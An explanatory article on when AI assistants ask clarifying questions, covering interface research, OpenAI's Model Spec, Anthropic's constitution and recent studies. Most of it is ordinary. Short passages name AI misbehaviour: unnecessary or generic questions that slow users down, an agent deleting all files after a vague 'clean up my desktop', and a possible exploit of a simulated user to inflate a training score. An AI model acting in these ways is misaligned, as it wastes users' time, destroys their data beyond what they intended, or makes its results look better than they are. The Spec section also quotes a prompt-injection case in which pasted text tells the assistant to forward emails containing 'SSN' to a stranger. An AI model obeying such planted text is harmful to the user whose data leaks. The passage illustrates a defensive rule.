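# How AI assistants should respond when users cannot fully express what they want

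## Which requirements a text prompt conveys poorly, and what an assistant can do

An AI assistant is a program, now built around a large language model, that carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as drafting letters, making pictures, writing code or filling in forms. Requests reach it through an input channel, which is usually typed text but sometimes speech, a photograph or a form. Typed text conveys many requirements well, but when it conveys one poorly, the assistant must choose whether to go ahead on a guess, ask, give the user another way to show what they want, or say that it cannot do what they asked. Interface designers worked on versions of this problem long before language models existed, and much of their vocabulary still applies.

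Suppose a shop owner types a request for a spring sale poster, with the logo 12 mm from the edge, in "a blue like the one in our shop", and with wording "a bit less stiff" than last year's. This request is underspecified because it leaves open several details that affect whether the result is right, and these details need different treatment.

### Four kinds of requirement in one poster

The 12 mm is the easiest part to put into words, though it looks like the most demanding, because a number with a unit means the same to everybody. But the owner has not said which edge they mean or how large the sheet is. If the poster has to fit an A3 frame in the shop window and the owner forgot to mention the frame, the sheet size is an omitted requirement, something the user could have said in words but did not. The assistant can find it out by asking a short question, or quite possibly by looking at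 last year's file.

A question helps less with the blue. The owner walks past it every morning and would spot a wrong shade immediately, but "sort of dusty, greener than navy" fits dozens of blues. This is a hard-to-verbalise requirement, one that the user knows or would recognise but that words convey poorly. "A bit less stiff" is another, because it gives the direction of the change but not the amount. If the assistant asks "which blue do you mean?", the owner has to rely again on words, which have just failed to identify the colour. A photograph of the shop front, a colour picker or four drafts side by side would help more.

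The owner may also need something they have never heard of. Printing firms commonly want the background colour to run about 3 mm past the cutting line, so that a slightly crooked cut leaves no white strip. For someone who has never sent a file to a printing firm, this is an undiscovered requirement, meaning something the task or the user needs that the user does not yet know about. Asking the owner what they would like won't reveal it, so the assistant has to know about it or look it up, and then mention it.

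A requirement is unattainable when the user states it clearly but the assistant cannot satisfy it, either alone or together with the others. Suppose the owner also asks for the logo to be 140 mm wide with 12 mm clear on both sides, but the sheet is A5, which is 148 mm wide. That leaves only 4 mm on each side, so no layout can satisfy both instructions. The assistant needs to tell the owner about the conflict and let them choose, since asking what they meant would not resolve it. Whether a requirement is attainable also depends on the assistant's tools. A layout program can easily place a logo 12 mm from an edge, while an image generator that works only from a description may be unable to guarantee that distance.

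These kinds are not always easy to tell apart. An owner who sees the first draft and dislikes its centred text may have had that preference all along or formed it on the spot, and an observer would find it hard to tell which. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) faced a similar difficulty in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 interactive AI systems from human–computer interaction research. Published descriptions of the systems do not reveal what users had in mind, so the researchers coded what each design assumes about the user. Some designs assume the user would accept any reasonable choice for an unstated detail, some assume the user has a specific answer that has not reached the system, and some assume the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them.

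A gap in a request does not always mean the user has a requirement in mind. If the owner does not care which typeface the opening hours appear in, the assistant should pick one. Requirements that a request fails to convey are also too varied to treat as a single category. The frame size and the blue are both examples, but a question that works for the frame size may well fail for the blue.

### From a wish to a result

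Much of the thinking about this goes back to *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985), which described two gulfs that a computer user has to cross. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and the person's judgement of whether it is what they wanted. On a typesetting system of the time, the shop owner would have faced the gulf of execution when searching the manual for the command to move a logo, and the gulf of evaluation when looking at a screen of codes that gave little idea of the printed page.

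Direct manipulation narrows both. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term for changing a visible object by acting on it, for example by dragging it. In his definition, as Hutchins and colleagues report it, the object stays on display, physical actions or labelled buttons replace complex syntax, and operations are quick, small and reversible, with effects that show immediately. One of their examples is a scatter plot whose points fall into two clusters. The rows behind one cluster may lie anywhere in the table, so they are tedious to pick out by description. The analyst can instead circle the points and treat them as a new data set. Similarly, the owner can drag a logo until it looks right, without thinking about coordinates.

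Hutchins and colleagues contrasted conversational interfaces, where the user and system discuss a world that the screen does not show, with interfaces that present a model world for the user to act in. In a conversation, people can refer back to an earlier remark but cannot act on it directly. They thought language was still better for some things, because it has powers of abstraction that dragging lacks. For example, the instruction "make all the prices bold" can save a lot of clicking on a long price list. They supported their claims with argument and examples, and admitted that they knew of no way to measure the trade-offs.

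In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model narrows the gulf of execution, because the user no longer has to work out a sequence of actions, but that difficulty then arises earlier, when the user forms an intention. In Norman's seven stages of using a system, the user sets a goal, forms an intention, plans the actions, carries them out, perceives what the system did, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Interface research mostly took the forming of intentions for granted, since a designer hardly needs to know why someone pressed the "Bold" button. With a prompt, forming the intention is nearly all of the user's work. Subramonyam and colleagues call this problem the "gulf of envisioning", meaning the distance between what the user first has in mind and a prompt written with an understanding of how the model could produce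 a good result.

"Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning" describes three gaps that users face when prompting a language model. In the capability gap, the user does not know how the task should be done. Someone who wants two pages cut to one, for example, has to decide what to keep and which nuances can go, and may never have thought about it. In the instruction gap, the user knows what they want but cannot find wording that gets the model to do it. The intentionality gap appears once the output arrives. A user who skipped the planning has nothing to compare the text with, and so cannot easily tell whether it could be better.

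Their running example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor," which leaves out that Taylor is the user's best friend, that the occasion is a retirement party, and that the toast should be funny, last about five minutes and mention golf. The user could easily put these requirements into words, so a fuller prompt or a few questions would fix the omission. The shop's blue falls in the instruction gap, where a longer prompt may not help much. The framework is theoretical. Subramonyam and colleagues drew it from cognitive science and applied it to existing interfaces for three kinds of task, but they did not count how often users fall into each gap.

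### Evidence that people lack the words

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2023) estimated in *The Articulation Barrier* that half the population of rich countries is not articulate enough in writing to use ChatGPT well. He inferred this from OECD surveys of adult reading, not from measurements of AI users. The surveys tested nearly 250,000 people between 2012 and 2017. In most of the rich countries, roughly half the adults scored below the level at which readers can construct meaning across longer stretches of text. Nielsen had found no large international studies of writing, but supposed that writing descriptive prose is harder than reading it.

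Even if the figure is about right, it concerns prose in general. A professional novelist could not describe the shop's blue in a text prompt either. Having trouble wording anything complicated is a separate problem from having requirements that are hard for anyone to put into words, though one user may have both.

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, on a small scale. It reports 30-minute interviews with 16 people about conversations with AI assistants that had gone wrong and how they had tried to fix them. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and academic institutions. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had little practice with complex tasks. One experienced user said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives." Another complained that the assistant got positions in visualisations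 wrong, and found the right ones hard to describe in words.

Judging by the participant numbers attached to the quotations, five of the eleven experienced users reported some trouble putting a want or a complaint into words. The remark about visual positions came from one person. These interviews show that even people who use these tools a great deal can have this trouble, but they cover far too few people to show how common it is. They also dealt mainly with feedback, which users give when they already have a response to point to. Writing the first prompt may be harder because users don't yet have one.

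Users often give no feedback on an assistant's responses. Sharma and colleagues cite a count of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, some of it no more specific than "wrong". Four of the five inexperienced users they studied had not known they could give feedback. Their second study, with 20 participants, found that people gave more and better feedback with a version of ChatGPT that had six added feedback aids than with ordinary ChatGPT. This suggests that the interface explains part of the lack of feedback. If an assistant guesses what a user wants, the user may not correct a wrong guess.

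People often disagree even on what to call a thing, which is much simpler to express than a colour or a tone. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, collected the words people chose for objects in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would therefore fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range for commands as 0.07 to 0.18, and lists words people might try when they want to get rid of a file: remove, delete, erase, kill, omit, destroy, lose, change, trash. Even 20 synonyms per command raised the chance of a match to only about 80%. In the text-editing data from Furnas and colleagues, even the same person describing the same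 sort of correction twice used the same main verb only about a third of the time.

Synonyms are mostly not a problem for a modern assistant, since a language model can treat "erase" and "delete" alike. Words with several meanings, such as "stiff", still are. Brennan reports from the same research that in an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command by it only 15% of the time. The people in these studies were naming definite objects and operations. They would probably agree even less on words for shades of blue or degrees of formality, although the 1987 data do not test that.

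Conversation does help. Brennan found that people who talk repeatedly about the same object settle on shared terms, including with computers. In experiments with a simulated database system, the system sometimes asked about a word directly, such as whether by "college" the user meant "school". Users adopted the system's word at the next opportunity 94% of the time when typing and 88% when speaking. When the system only used its own word in an answer, the figures were 37% and 58%. An assistant can offer the owner words in the same way, by asking "more of a slate or more of a teal?", though the two may still mean different colours by "slate".

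### What the assistant can do

Inferring the missing details from context requires the least effort from the user. Last year's poster file may contain the sheet size and perhaps the exact code for the shop's blue. The owner never notices that anything was missing if the assistant infers correctly, but may not notice a mistake until the posters come back from the printer.

An assistant that is less sure can guess and state its assumption, for example, "I've made this A3, so tell me if your frame is a different size." The owner can then catch a wrong guess if they read the sentence and are able to judge it. This works for details with plain names, but a six-digit colour code would mean nothing to most shop owners, who would do better to look at the colour.

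When a user omits requirements, the natural remedy is for the assistant to ask clarifying questions before or while acting. People do this unprompted. In *Beyond Prompts* (2024), four users each worked on a task with GPT-4 and then with a human assistant. The human assistants asked about context, reasons and examples, and checked whether the user was satisfied, while GPT-4 mostly just answered. The comparison involved four pairs of people and a model from 2023, so it is now of historical interest. Researchers have since trained models to ask clarifying questions, for example about missing details before they generate an image.

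Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the direction of alignment research, object that methods for training models to ask questions treat the user's intent as fixed and merely hidden. They say people often turn to an assistant while their goals are still vague, and work out what they want as they go. They tried two models trained for this sort of collaboration on scenarios in writing, education and advice. One often handed over polished work before the user had made the important decisions, and the other tended to ask generic questions that slowed the work. These were qualitative trials with chosen examples, so they show that the failures happen but not how often. The objection is strongest for undiscovered requirements, where the user has no answer to give, and has little force for requirements the user can measure, such as the size of a window frame.

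For the blue and the logo, the assistant can offer a structured control, such as a form, menu, slider, toggle or canvas, that lets the owner enter a value or position directly instead of describing it. The owner can pick the colour from a palette and drag the logo into place. A slider can also adjust tone, and some tools build their sliders from the words of the prompt. Ram and colleagues point out that users of such controls can express only what the available parameters can represent. For example, a formality slider will not help if the owner dislikes the jokes in last year's wording.

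An assistant can show examples for the user to choose from, because recognising is easier than describing. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". Ram and colleagues found that systems everywhere tend to produce something first and let the user react, now that producing candidates takes little effort. They consider the tactic overused, since designers fall back on it even when the user has a well-formed intention and could simply state it. The right answer also has to be among the examples, and a user who is shown four unsuitable blues may just take the least bad one. Seeing examples can also limit the user's own ideas. Subramonyam and colleagues cite research in which people fixate on the first solutions they see, and Jo and colleagues list this kind of anchoring among the main harms of producing a finished result too early.

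The last response is flagging, which means telling the user which requirement the assistant has not met, may not have met, or cannot meet. The assistant should flag the A5 sheet with the 140 mm logo, and also the 12 mm margin if the tool it used to make the poster gives it no way to check the distance. Flagging is easy to combine with the other responses, and a single poster may need most of them: an inference about the sheet, a palette for the blue, two or three sample sentences for the tone, and a warning about the margin. According to Ram and colleagues, most of the systems they reviewed commit to one mechanism and do not switch when the user's needs change.

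### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take time and try people's patience, so an assistant should ask one only when the expected improvement in the result outweighs that burden.

Suppose the right poster is worth 10 to the owner, a wrong one is worth 2, and the assistant's best guess is right with probability 0.7. Guessing is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average. If the owner can answer the question, the assistant makes the right poster, worth 10, so asking gains 2.4. If the interruption reduces that gain by 1, asking is still worthwhile.

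That calculation assumes the owner can answer. Suppose the owner can describe the right blue in words only 30% of the time, and the assistant falls back on its guess otherwise. The gain from asking drops to 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72, which is less than the effort of 1, so asking is no longer worthwhile. Rephrasing the question would not help much, because the owner would still have to answer in words. Now suppose a colour picker takes a little more effort, say 1.5, but lets the owner find the right blue 90% of the time. The gain is then 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16, so the picker is worth offering.

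In general, the gain from asking is

a × (1 − p) × (R − W),

where a is the probability that the user can give a usable answer, p is the probability that the guess is right anyway, and R and W are the values of a right and a wrong result. Asking pays when the gain exceeds the cost. With the numbers above, the owner has to be able to answer at least 42% of the time. For an undiscovered requirement a is close to zero, at least as long as the question is about what the user wants, and the assistant does better to explain the requirement than to ask about it. For an unattainable one, no answer about what the user meant makes R available.

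The formula treats a and p as independent, which is probably wrong. An assistant will often find it hard to guess what a user finds hard to describe. If the assistant guesses the blue correctly only 40% of the time, the typed question is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 8 = 1.44 even when the owner can answer only 30% of the time, which makes asking worthwhile. The colour picker would still be much better, with a gain of 4.32, so the typed question makes sense mainly when the assistant has no picker to offer.

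## Written rules on when to ask, and what models do with ambiguous questions

Some AI companies have written down when their models should ask a question. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and Anthropic does it in what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies use these documents in training, but that does not guarantee the behaviour. The models that researchers have measured asked questions far less often than people do.

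### OpenAI's default is to attempt the task

OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking, which is an informal version of the value-of-a-question calculation. In ordinary conversation, this usually favours answering without asking first. When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". A robust answer is presumably one that serves the user under any likely reading. If someone asks when a shop opens at the weekend, the assistant can give the hours for both days.

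The assistant should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, the user's history and its background knowledge. A user who pastes an error message without any instruction probably wants an explanation, and one who pastes code with failing tests probably wants a fix. The assistant should also assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", so that it does not ask trivial questions. This assumption is sensible for omitted requirements that have a usual answer, but it does not help with the blue of a particular shop front, because the average person has no view on it.

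### Four requests and four answers

The October 2025 version of the Spec has four examples that call for different responses. In the first, a user wants help with a Valentine's card, and the assistant should ask for details. A good card depends on who the recipient is and what the two people have done together, which the assistant can't guess but the user can type in a few seconds.

When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should guess which Rochester they mean and state the guess. The largest Rochester is in New York, and another well-known one is in Minnesota. If the assistant lists the New York colleges and says it assumed New York, a user who meant Minnesota can correct it in a few seconds. If it doesn't state the assumption, that user might take a while to realize the list is for the wrong city.

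The third user wants the Giants' roster, which could mean the football team in New York or the baseball team in San Francisco. The assistant should ask which one, unless it remembers something about the user that shows which team they mean. The similar Rochester case calls for a guess instead, probably because one Rochester is much bigger than the other, whereas neither Giants team is a safe guess. A small change in how likely the guess is to be right can change the recommended behaviour. Still, in the Giants case an assistant could reasonably give both rosters, or guess and say so.

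In the last example, a developer wants code translated from one programming language to another, and the assistant should not ask a clarifying question. Developers often send requests from a program that expects the output in an exact format. OpenAI points out that in such applications the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user at all. A clarifying question might go to a program that tries to run it as code. So even when a request is ambiguous, whether to ask depends partly on who or what will receive the question.

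All four examples concern things the user could easily put into words, so they give little guidance for a user who can only answer "I'd know it if I saw it".

### Asking before acting

A wrong guess about Rochester is easy to correct. Mistakes can do much more harm when the assistant works as an agent, taking actions such as sending email, buying tickets or changing files. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. When an agent is unsure what the user wants, it should keep the expected irreversible harm as low as possible.

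Sometimes the assistant can do that by choosing an action that is easier to undo. In one example, a user asks it to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete six months of old promotional email. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional messages instead of deleting them. The user still has to approve the plan, but a mistake about which messages they consider promotional matters much less if the messages are archived.

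Another user wants the assistant to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. The assistant should set out the whole plan and ask for approval once. The plan includes details the user never mentioned, such as non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. Correcting a proposed budget is probably easier than answering an open question about it, although a user in a hurry may approve the figure without reading it.

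OpenAI calls this kind of agreement a "scope of autonomy". It covers what the agent may try to do, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The scope can also come from the product. For example, a programmer who has switched on a setting that applies code changes automatically has already given the agent permission to edit the file. OpenAI suggests recording scopes in a partly structured format, somewhat like a form, with fields such as the permitted tools and the maximum cost.

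The scope should not be too narrow either. If the agent asks for approval of every trivial step, it wastes users' time, and they may start approving everything out of habit, including the steps that matter.

OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards asking before any potentially harmful action when an instruction may not fit what the user otherwise seems to want, when the user may have made a slip such as leaving out a "not", or when it is unclear where the instruction came from. To illustrate the third case, OpenAI describes a user who pastes in an article about productivity and wants a summary to email to their team. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward the results to a stranger. The assistant should draft the summary, but ask whether the user really meant the last instruction before acting on it.

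### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update added principles for teenage users, and an August 2026 update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists faithfulness to human intent first among the five values that now organise the document.

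OpenAI's approach to unclear requests seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. It should also check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. For instance, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

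OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the "user" level, which users and developers can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit.

The new section on context is more relevant to whether an assistant should ask. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should not use a remembered fact merely because it is available, since the fact may be out of date or the model may have misread it. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference. An inferred preference may not override an explicit instruction from the same person. When a case is unclear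 or sensitive, or the action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user before paying one with changed bank details.

The rule "look in the context first" therefore takes more care to apply than it seems. If a user asked about a San Francisco baseball game a year ago because a cousin was visiting, that may not be enough to tell whether "the Giants" now means the San Francisco baseball team or the New York football team.

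Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples do not show what the model should do in a difficult case. The invoice example seems to have this problem, because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and almost anyone would check them. An invoice 15% higher than last month's would be a harder example, because reasonable people would disagree about whether to interrupt the user.

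### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 leaves more to the model's judgement. Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and should ask for clarification when there is genuine ambiguity. Suppose the shop owner with the sale poster asks Claude to correct Saturday's opening time. Correcting the large heading but leaving the old time in the small print would be too literal, and rewriting the slogan as well would be too liberal. Claude can avoid both mistakes without asking a question, because a sensible reader can tell what the owner wants.

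Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The two approaches probably lead to similar behaviour on most unclear requests. Neither company gives a number for how unsure a model must be before it asks, and "genuine" in one document is about as imprecise as "as appropriate" in the other. How often a model asks in practice therefore depends heavily on training.

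### What models did with ambiguous questions

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They drew 1,000 factual questions at random from the AmbigQA dataset, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. Each ambiguous question came with more specific versions, about 4.3 on average. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

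The researchers took three measurements on each of ten models. They compared the model's answers to the questions with the reference answers. Separately, they asked the model to judge whether each question was ambiguous. They then used another model, GPT-5 nano, to classify the responses from the first test as containing an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. They took each measurement with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

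Most of the models correctly labelled many of the ambiguous questions, often 60 to 80%. But when responding, models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time and rarely asked what the user meant. The Claude models asked most often, and did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The retrieved passages improved the answers but made clarifying questions even rarer. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But the passages did not help models recognise ambiguity, and mostly made them more likely to call a question clear. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the presence of relevant text as a sign that the question is answerable. A passage about the 1982 film provides the name of an actress, but no evidence of which film the user had in mind. This complicates OpenAI's rule about looking in the context first,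 because only some kinds of context bear on what the user meant.

The 5% is not the rate at which models behave correctly. The models had been asked to answer the questions, which may have discouraged them from asking one back. The classification also had no category for responses that state an assumption or cover several readings. Listing all three Annies, for example, answers the question without asking for clarification, and would be acceptable under OpenAI's rules. Wrong answers to factual questions like these also do little harm, so the rules would often favour a guess.

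The models tended to label clear questions ambiguous too, so their ability to recognise ambiguity was less impressive than it first appears. Without the passages, several of them recognised fewer than half of the clear questions. For example, a model that correctly labels 70% of the ambiguous questions and 40% of the clear ones is also labelling 60% of the clear ones ambiguous, which is only slightly better than guessing without reading the question. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. The models clearly asked much less often than they reported ambiguity, but some of what looks like hidden knowledge may just be a readiness to answer "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility.

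Compared with human annotators, models also attributed ambiguity too often to a name shared by several people or things, and too rarely to an unclear level of detail. For example, someone who asks "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" might want a continent, a front or a single battle. A model trained simply to ask more questions might ask which Ben Stone the user means, but still fail to notice when the level of detail is unclear.

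The study's figures are weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol or other models of 2026 because the models it tested are old. OpenAI released the newest, GPT-4.1, to developers in April 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, three months before Su and Cardie's paper appeared. Meanwhile, OpenAI has given users other ways to catch a misunderstanding. For example, since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan at the start, so users can redirect it while it works. OpenAI presented the model as needing "less back and forth", which suggests that the company sees fewer exchanges as an improvement.

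Logs of real conversations show a pattern similar to the AmbigQA results. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of people talking to AI assistants and to each other. The assistants were a third as likely as people to start a clarification, and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Conversations in which the two sides failed to establish a shared understanding early on were also more likely to break down later. Some of the gap may come from the tasks. The human conversations included restaurant and hotel bookings, which require details such as the number of guests, while a chatbot can at least attempt many of the requests it receives without further details.

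### Why models answer, and how training could change that

Su and Cardie blame the way companies train their models. In a common method, people compare responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If those people see a complete answer as more helpful than a question, the model learns not to express uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, but Su and Cardie's experiments did not test it, because they measured finished models and never varied the training.

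Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected a more specific fault, that raters judge a response only on the conversation so far. Suppose 60% of people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean the city in New York and 40% mean the one in Minnesota. To a rater comparing a list of New York colleges with the reply "Which Rochester do you mean?", the list looks useful and the question looks like a delay, especially if the rater was already thinking of New York.

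To fix this, the researchers judge each reply by the final answer it leads to. When the assistant asks a clarifying question, a language model plays the user and answers according to one of the possible meanings, and the assistant then gives its final answer. The researchers repeat this for the other meanings and compare the final answers with what each user wanted. In the Rochester example, the direct list satisfies 60% of users, while asking first can satisfy all of them if the assistant knows the colleges in both cities, so training on these comparisons rewards asking.

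The same procedure can also discourage questions. If 98% of users meant New York, asking would help only 2% of them, and even a small penalty for the extra turn would make the direct answer better. Zhang and colleagues trained models to decide when to ask as well as how. Compared with standard ways of labelling the training data, their method scored about 5% higher on recovering the answers different users wanted and about 3% higher on accuracy in deciding whether to ask. These gains are modest and come from factual questions whose possible meanings are easy to list.

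A simulated user of this kind can state what it means, so it suits cases where a user has left out a requirement. If developers trained an assistant the same way on requests about colours, the simulated user might readily answer "a dusty slate blue, slightly green", and the assistant would learn that such questions work, even though a real shop owner might have no idea how to answer them.

### The case against asking more

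Training models to ask whenever they judge a request to be ambiguous is a bad way to make them ask more often, because they tend to see ambiguity in clear questions. The imaginary model from earlier correctly labels 70% of ambiguous questions and 40% of clear ones, so it mislabels the other 60% of clear ones as ambiguous. On Su and Cardie's 1,000 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 402 ambiguous questions and 255 clear ones, so about 39% of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. That sample has an unusually high share of questions labelled ambiguous compared with everyday use. If only a fifth of requests were ambiguous, the same model would ask 140 useful questions and 480 unnecessary ones per thousand requests, making 77% of its questions unnecessary.

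People would soon tire of such an assistant or start answering its questions without thinking, as OpenAI fears they will with repeated confirmations. Generic questions also slowed the work in the trials by Jo and colleagues. It is better to train models to ask when the likely interpretations lead to different results and a wrong choice would have serious consequences.

Many real ambiguities fail that test. One of Su and Cardie's examples is "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain. The assistant can give both dates in one sentence, which the user can read faster than they could answer a question about where they live.

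## Image requests: training an assistant to ask about missing details

An assistant that doesn't know which country's MasterChef Junior a user means can give both dates, but when it draws a breakfast table, it has to choose between oak and glass. A picture includes many details the user never mentioned. Most of them don't matter, and which ones do depends on what the picture is for. In a furniture catalogue, for example, the wood of the table matters more than the food on it. That example comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, in which M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask about details missing from image requests and tested it on 76 people.

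To train the assistant, the researchers start from a complete description of a picture and remove parts of it, so they know exactly what the assistant has to find out. The training uses no recorded conversations with real users.

### From a full description to a vague request

The descriptions come from DOCCI, a collection of photographs that people have described in great detail. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, split each description into separate details. It gave each detail a weight between 0 and 1 for its likely importance and wrote a yes/no question to check it. The researchers kept the 479 descriptions that yielded at least 20 details. They hid 1 to 15 details from each, about eight on average, and important details were more likely to be hidden. Gemini then rewrote what was left as a request of one to three sentences.

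One of the photographs shows a road sign. The request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. It leaves out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign (weight 0.9), the blue sky (0.7) and a tree (0.5). An assistant that drew this picture without asking would have to guess what the sign warns about.

The assistant sees only the request and asks one question at a time. Gemini plays the user. It has the whole description but is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks, give one detail at a time, deflect open-ended questions, and say it has no preference about anything the description doesn't cover. When the questions end, the assistant writes a full description for an image generator. Gemini also acts as the judge, reading the assistant's description and answering a yes/no question about each hidden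 detail, such as whether the sign has a horse and buggy on it.

The score is the share of the hidden details that the assistant recovered, counted by weight:

recovered utility = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of hidden details, wᵢ is the weight of detail i, and cᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that detail in the final description and 0 if not.

Suppose the only hidden details were the horse and buggy (weight 0.9), the sky (0.7) and the tree (0.5). Their weights add up to 2.1. An assistant that learned about the sky as well as the horse and buggy would score (0.9 + 0.7) / 2.1 = 0.76. One that learned about the sky and the tree would score lower, (0.7 + 0.5) / 2.1 = 0.57, because it missed the most important detail.

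In training, however, the researchers gave every detail the same weight, so both conversations would have scored 0.67. They report that this changed none of their comparisons. Across 15 evaluations, the weighted and unweighted averages differed by at most 0.014 and ranked the results in the same order. That makes the results easier to trust, but it also means the experiment offers little evidence about the furniture catalogue. The weights came from a model that read the description without knowing what the picture was for, and the assistant learned to recover as many details as it could without having to learn that the table matters more to one user than to another.

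### Practice on simulated users

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. M R and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For each request, it held 32 separate conversations with the simulated user, and each conversation was compared with the average. If the 32 conversations recovered half of the hidden details on average, one that recovered three quarters counted as +0.25 and one that recovered a quarter counted as −0.25. Training made a conversation's questions and final description more likely if this number was positive and less likely if it was negative.

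Comparing conversations about the same request also reduces the credit for easy guesses. If most of the 32 descriptions mention a blue sky because the request included the word "daytime", the sky hardly affects how the conversations rank.

The researchers trained two versions of the assistant, each in more than 70,000 conversations. One trained with a patient user who answers every question, and the other with an impatient user who may stop at any point but is more likely to stop later than earlier. With a budget of eight questions, the impatient user has about a 35% chance of answering at most four. Both versions asked one question per hidden detail unless the user stopped first, and they were not told how many details were hidden or how patient the user was.

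For testing, the researchers added two other question budgets. In one, the assistant could not ask anything. In the other, it could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, deciding after each answer whether to continue.

The reward did not penalize asking questions, so only the budget and the user's patience limited how much the assistant asked. The assistant therefore had no incentive to keep its questions short. In the simulations, the trained versions' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's.

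### Better questions or better guesses

An assistant could raise its score without learning to ask useful questions, by learning what DOCCI photographs tend to contain and adding those things to every description. The test without questions checks for this. In that test, the untrained model recovered 14.8% of the hidden details and the version trained on patient users recovered 13.6%, so training had not made it better at guessing.

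With one question per hidden detail and a patient user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. Asking questions raised recovery by about 13 percentage points for the untrained model and 65 for the trained one. The version trained on impatient users did almost as well, at 76.4%, although it had also become slightly better at guessing, recovering 18.2% without questions.

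The trained assistant might also have exploited the simulated user, for instance by asking questions so broad that they drew out several details at once. To check, M R and colleagues had a judge go through 667 of the simulated user's answers. An answer contained 1.06 hidden details on average, though 31% contained two or more. The simulated user volunteered only 1% of the details, but 81% came in reply to questions that named a topic, such as the background, without naming the particular property. The researchers conclude that the assistant got its score mostly by asking. That seems right, but broad questions are easier for a simulated user, which can look up the answer in its description, than for a person who still has to work out what the background should look like.

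Training the assistant on impatient users did not help it recover more details when the simulated user could stop early. It recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained on patient users.

Neither version was good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, they usually asked fewer than there were hidden details, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one per detail. This is not surprising, since the training never covered that decision. Still, they asked more than the untrained model, which rarely asked when it had the choice, much like the models Su and Cardie tested on ambiguous questions.

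### The study with people

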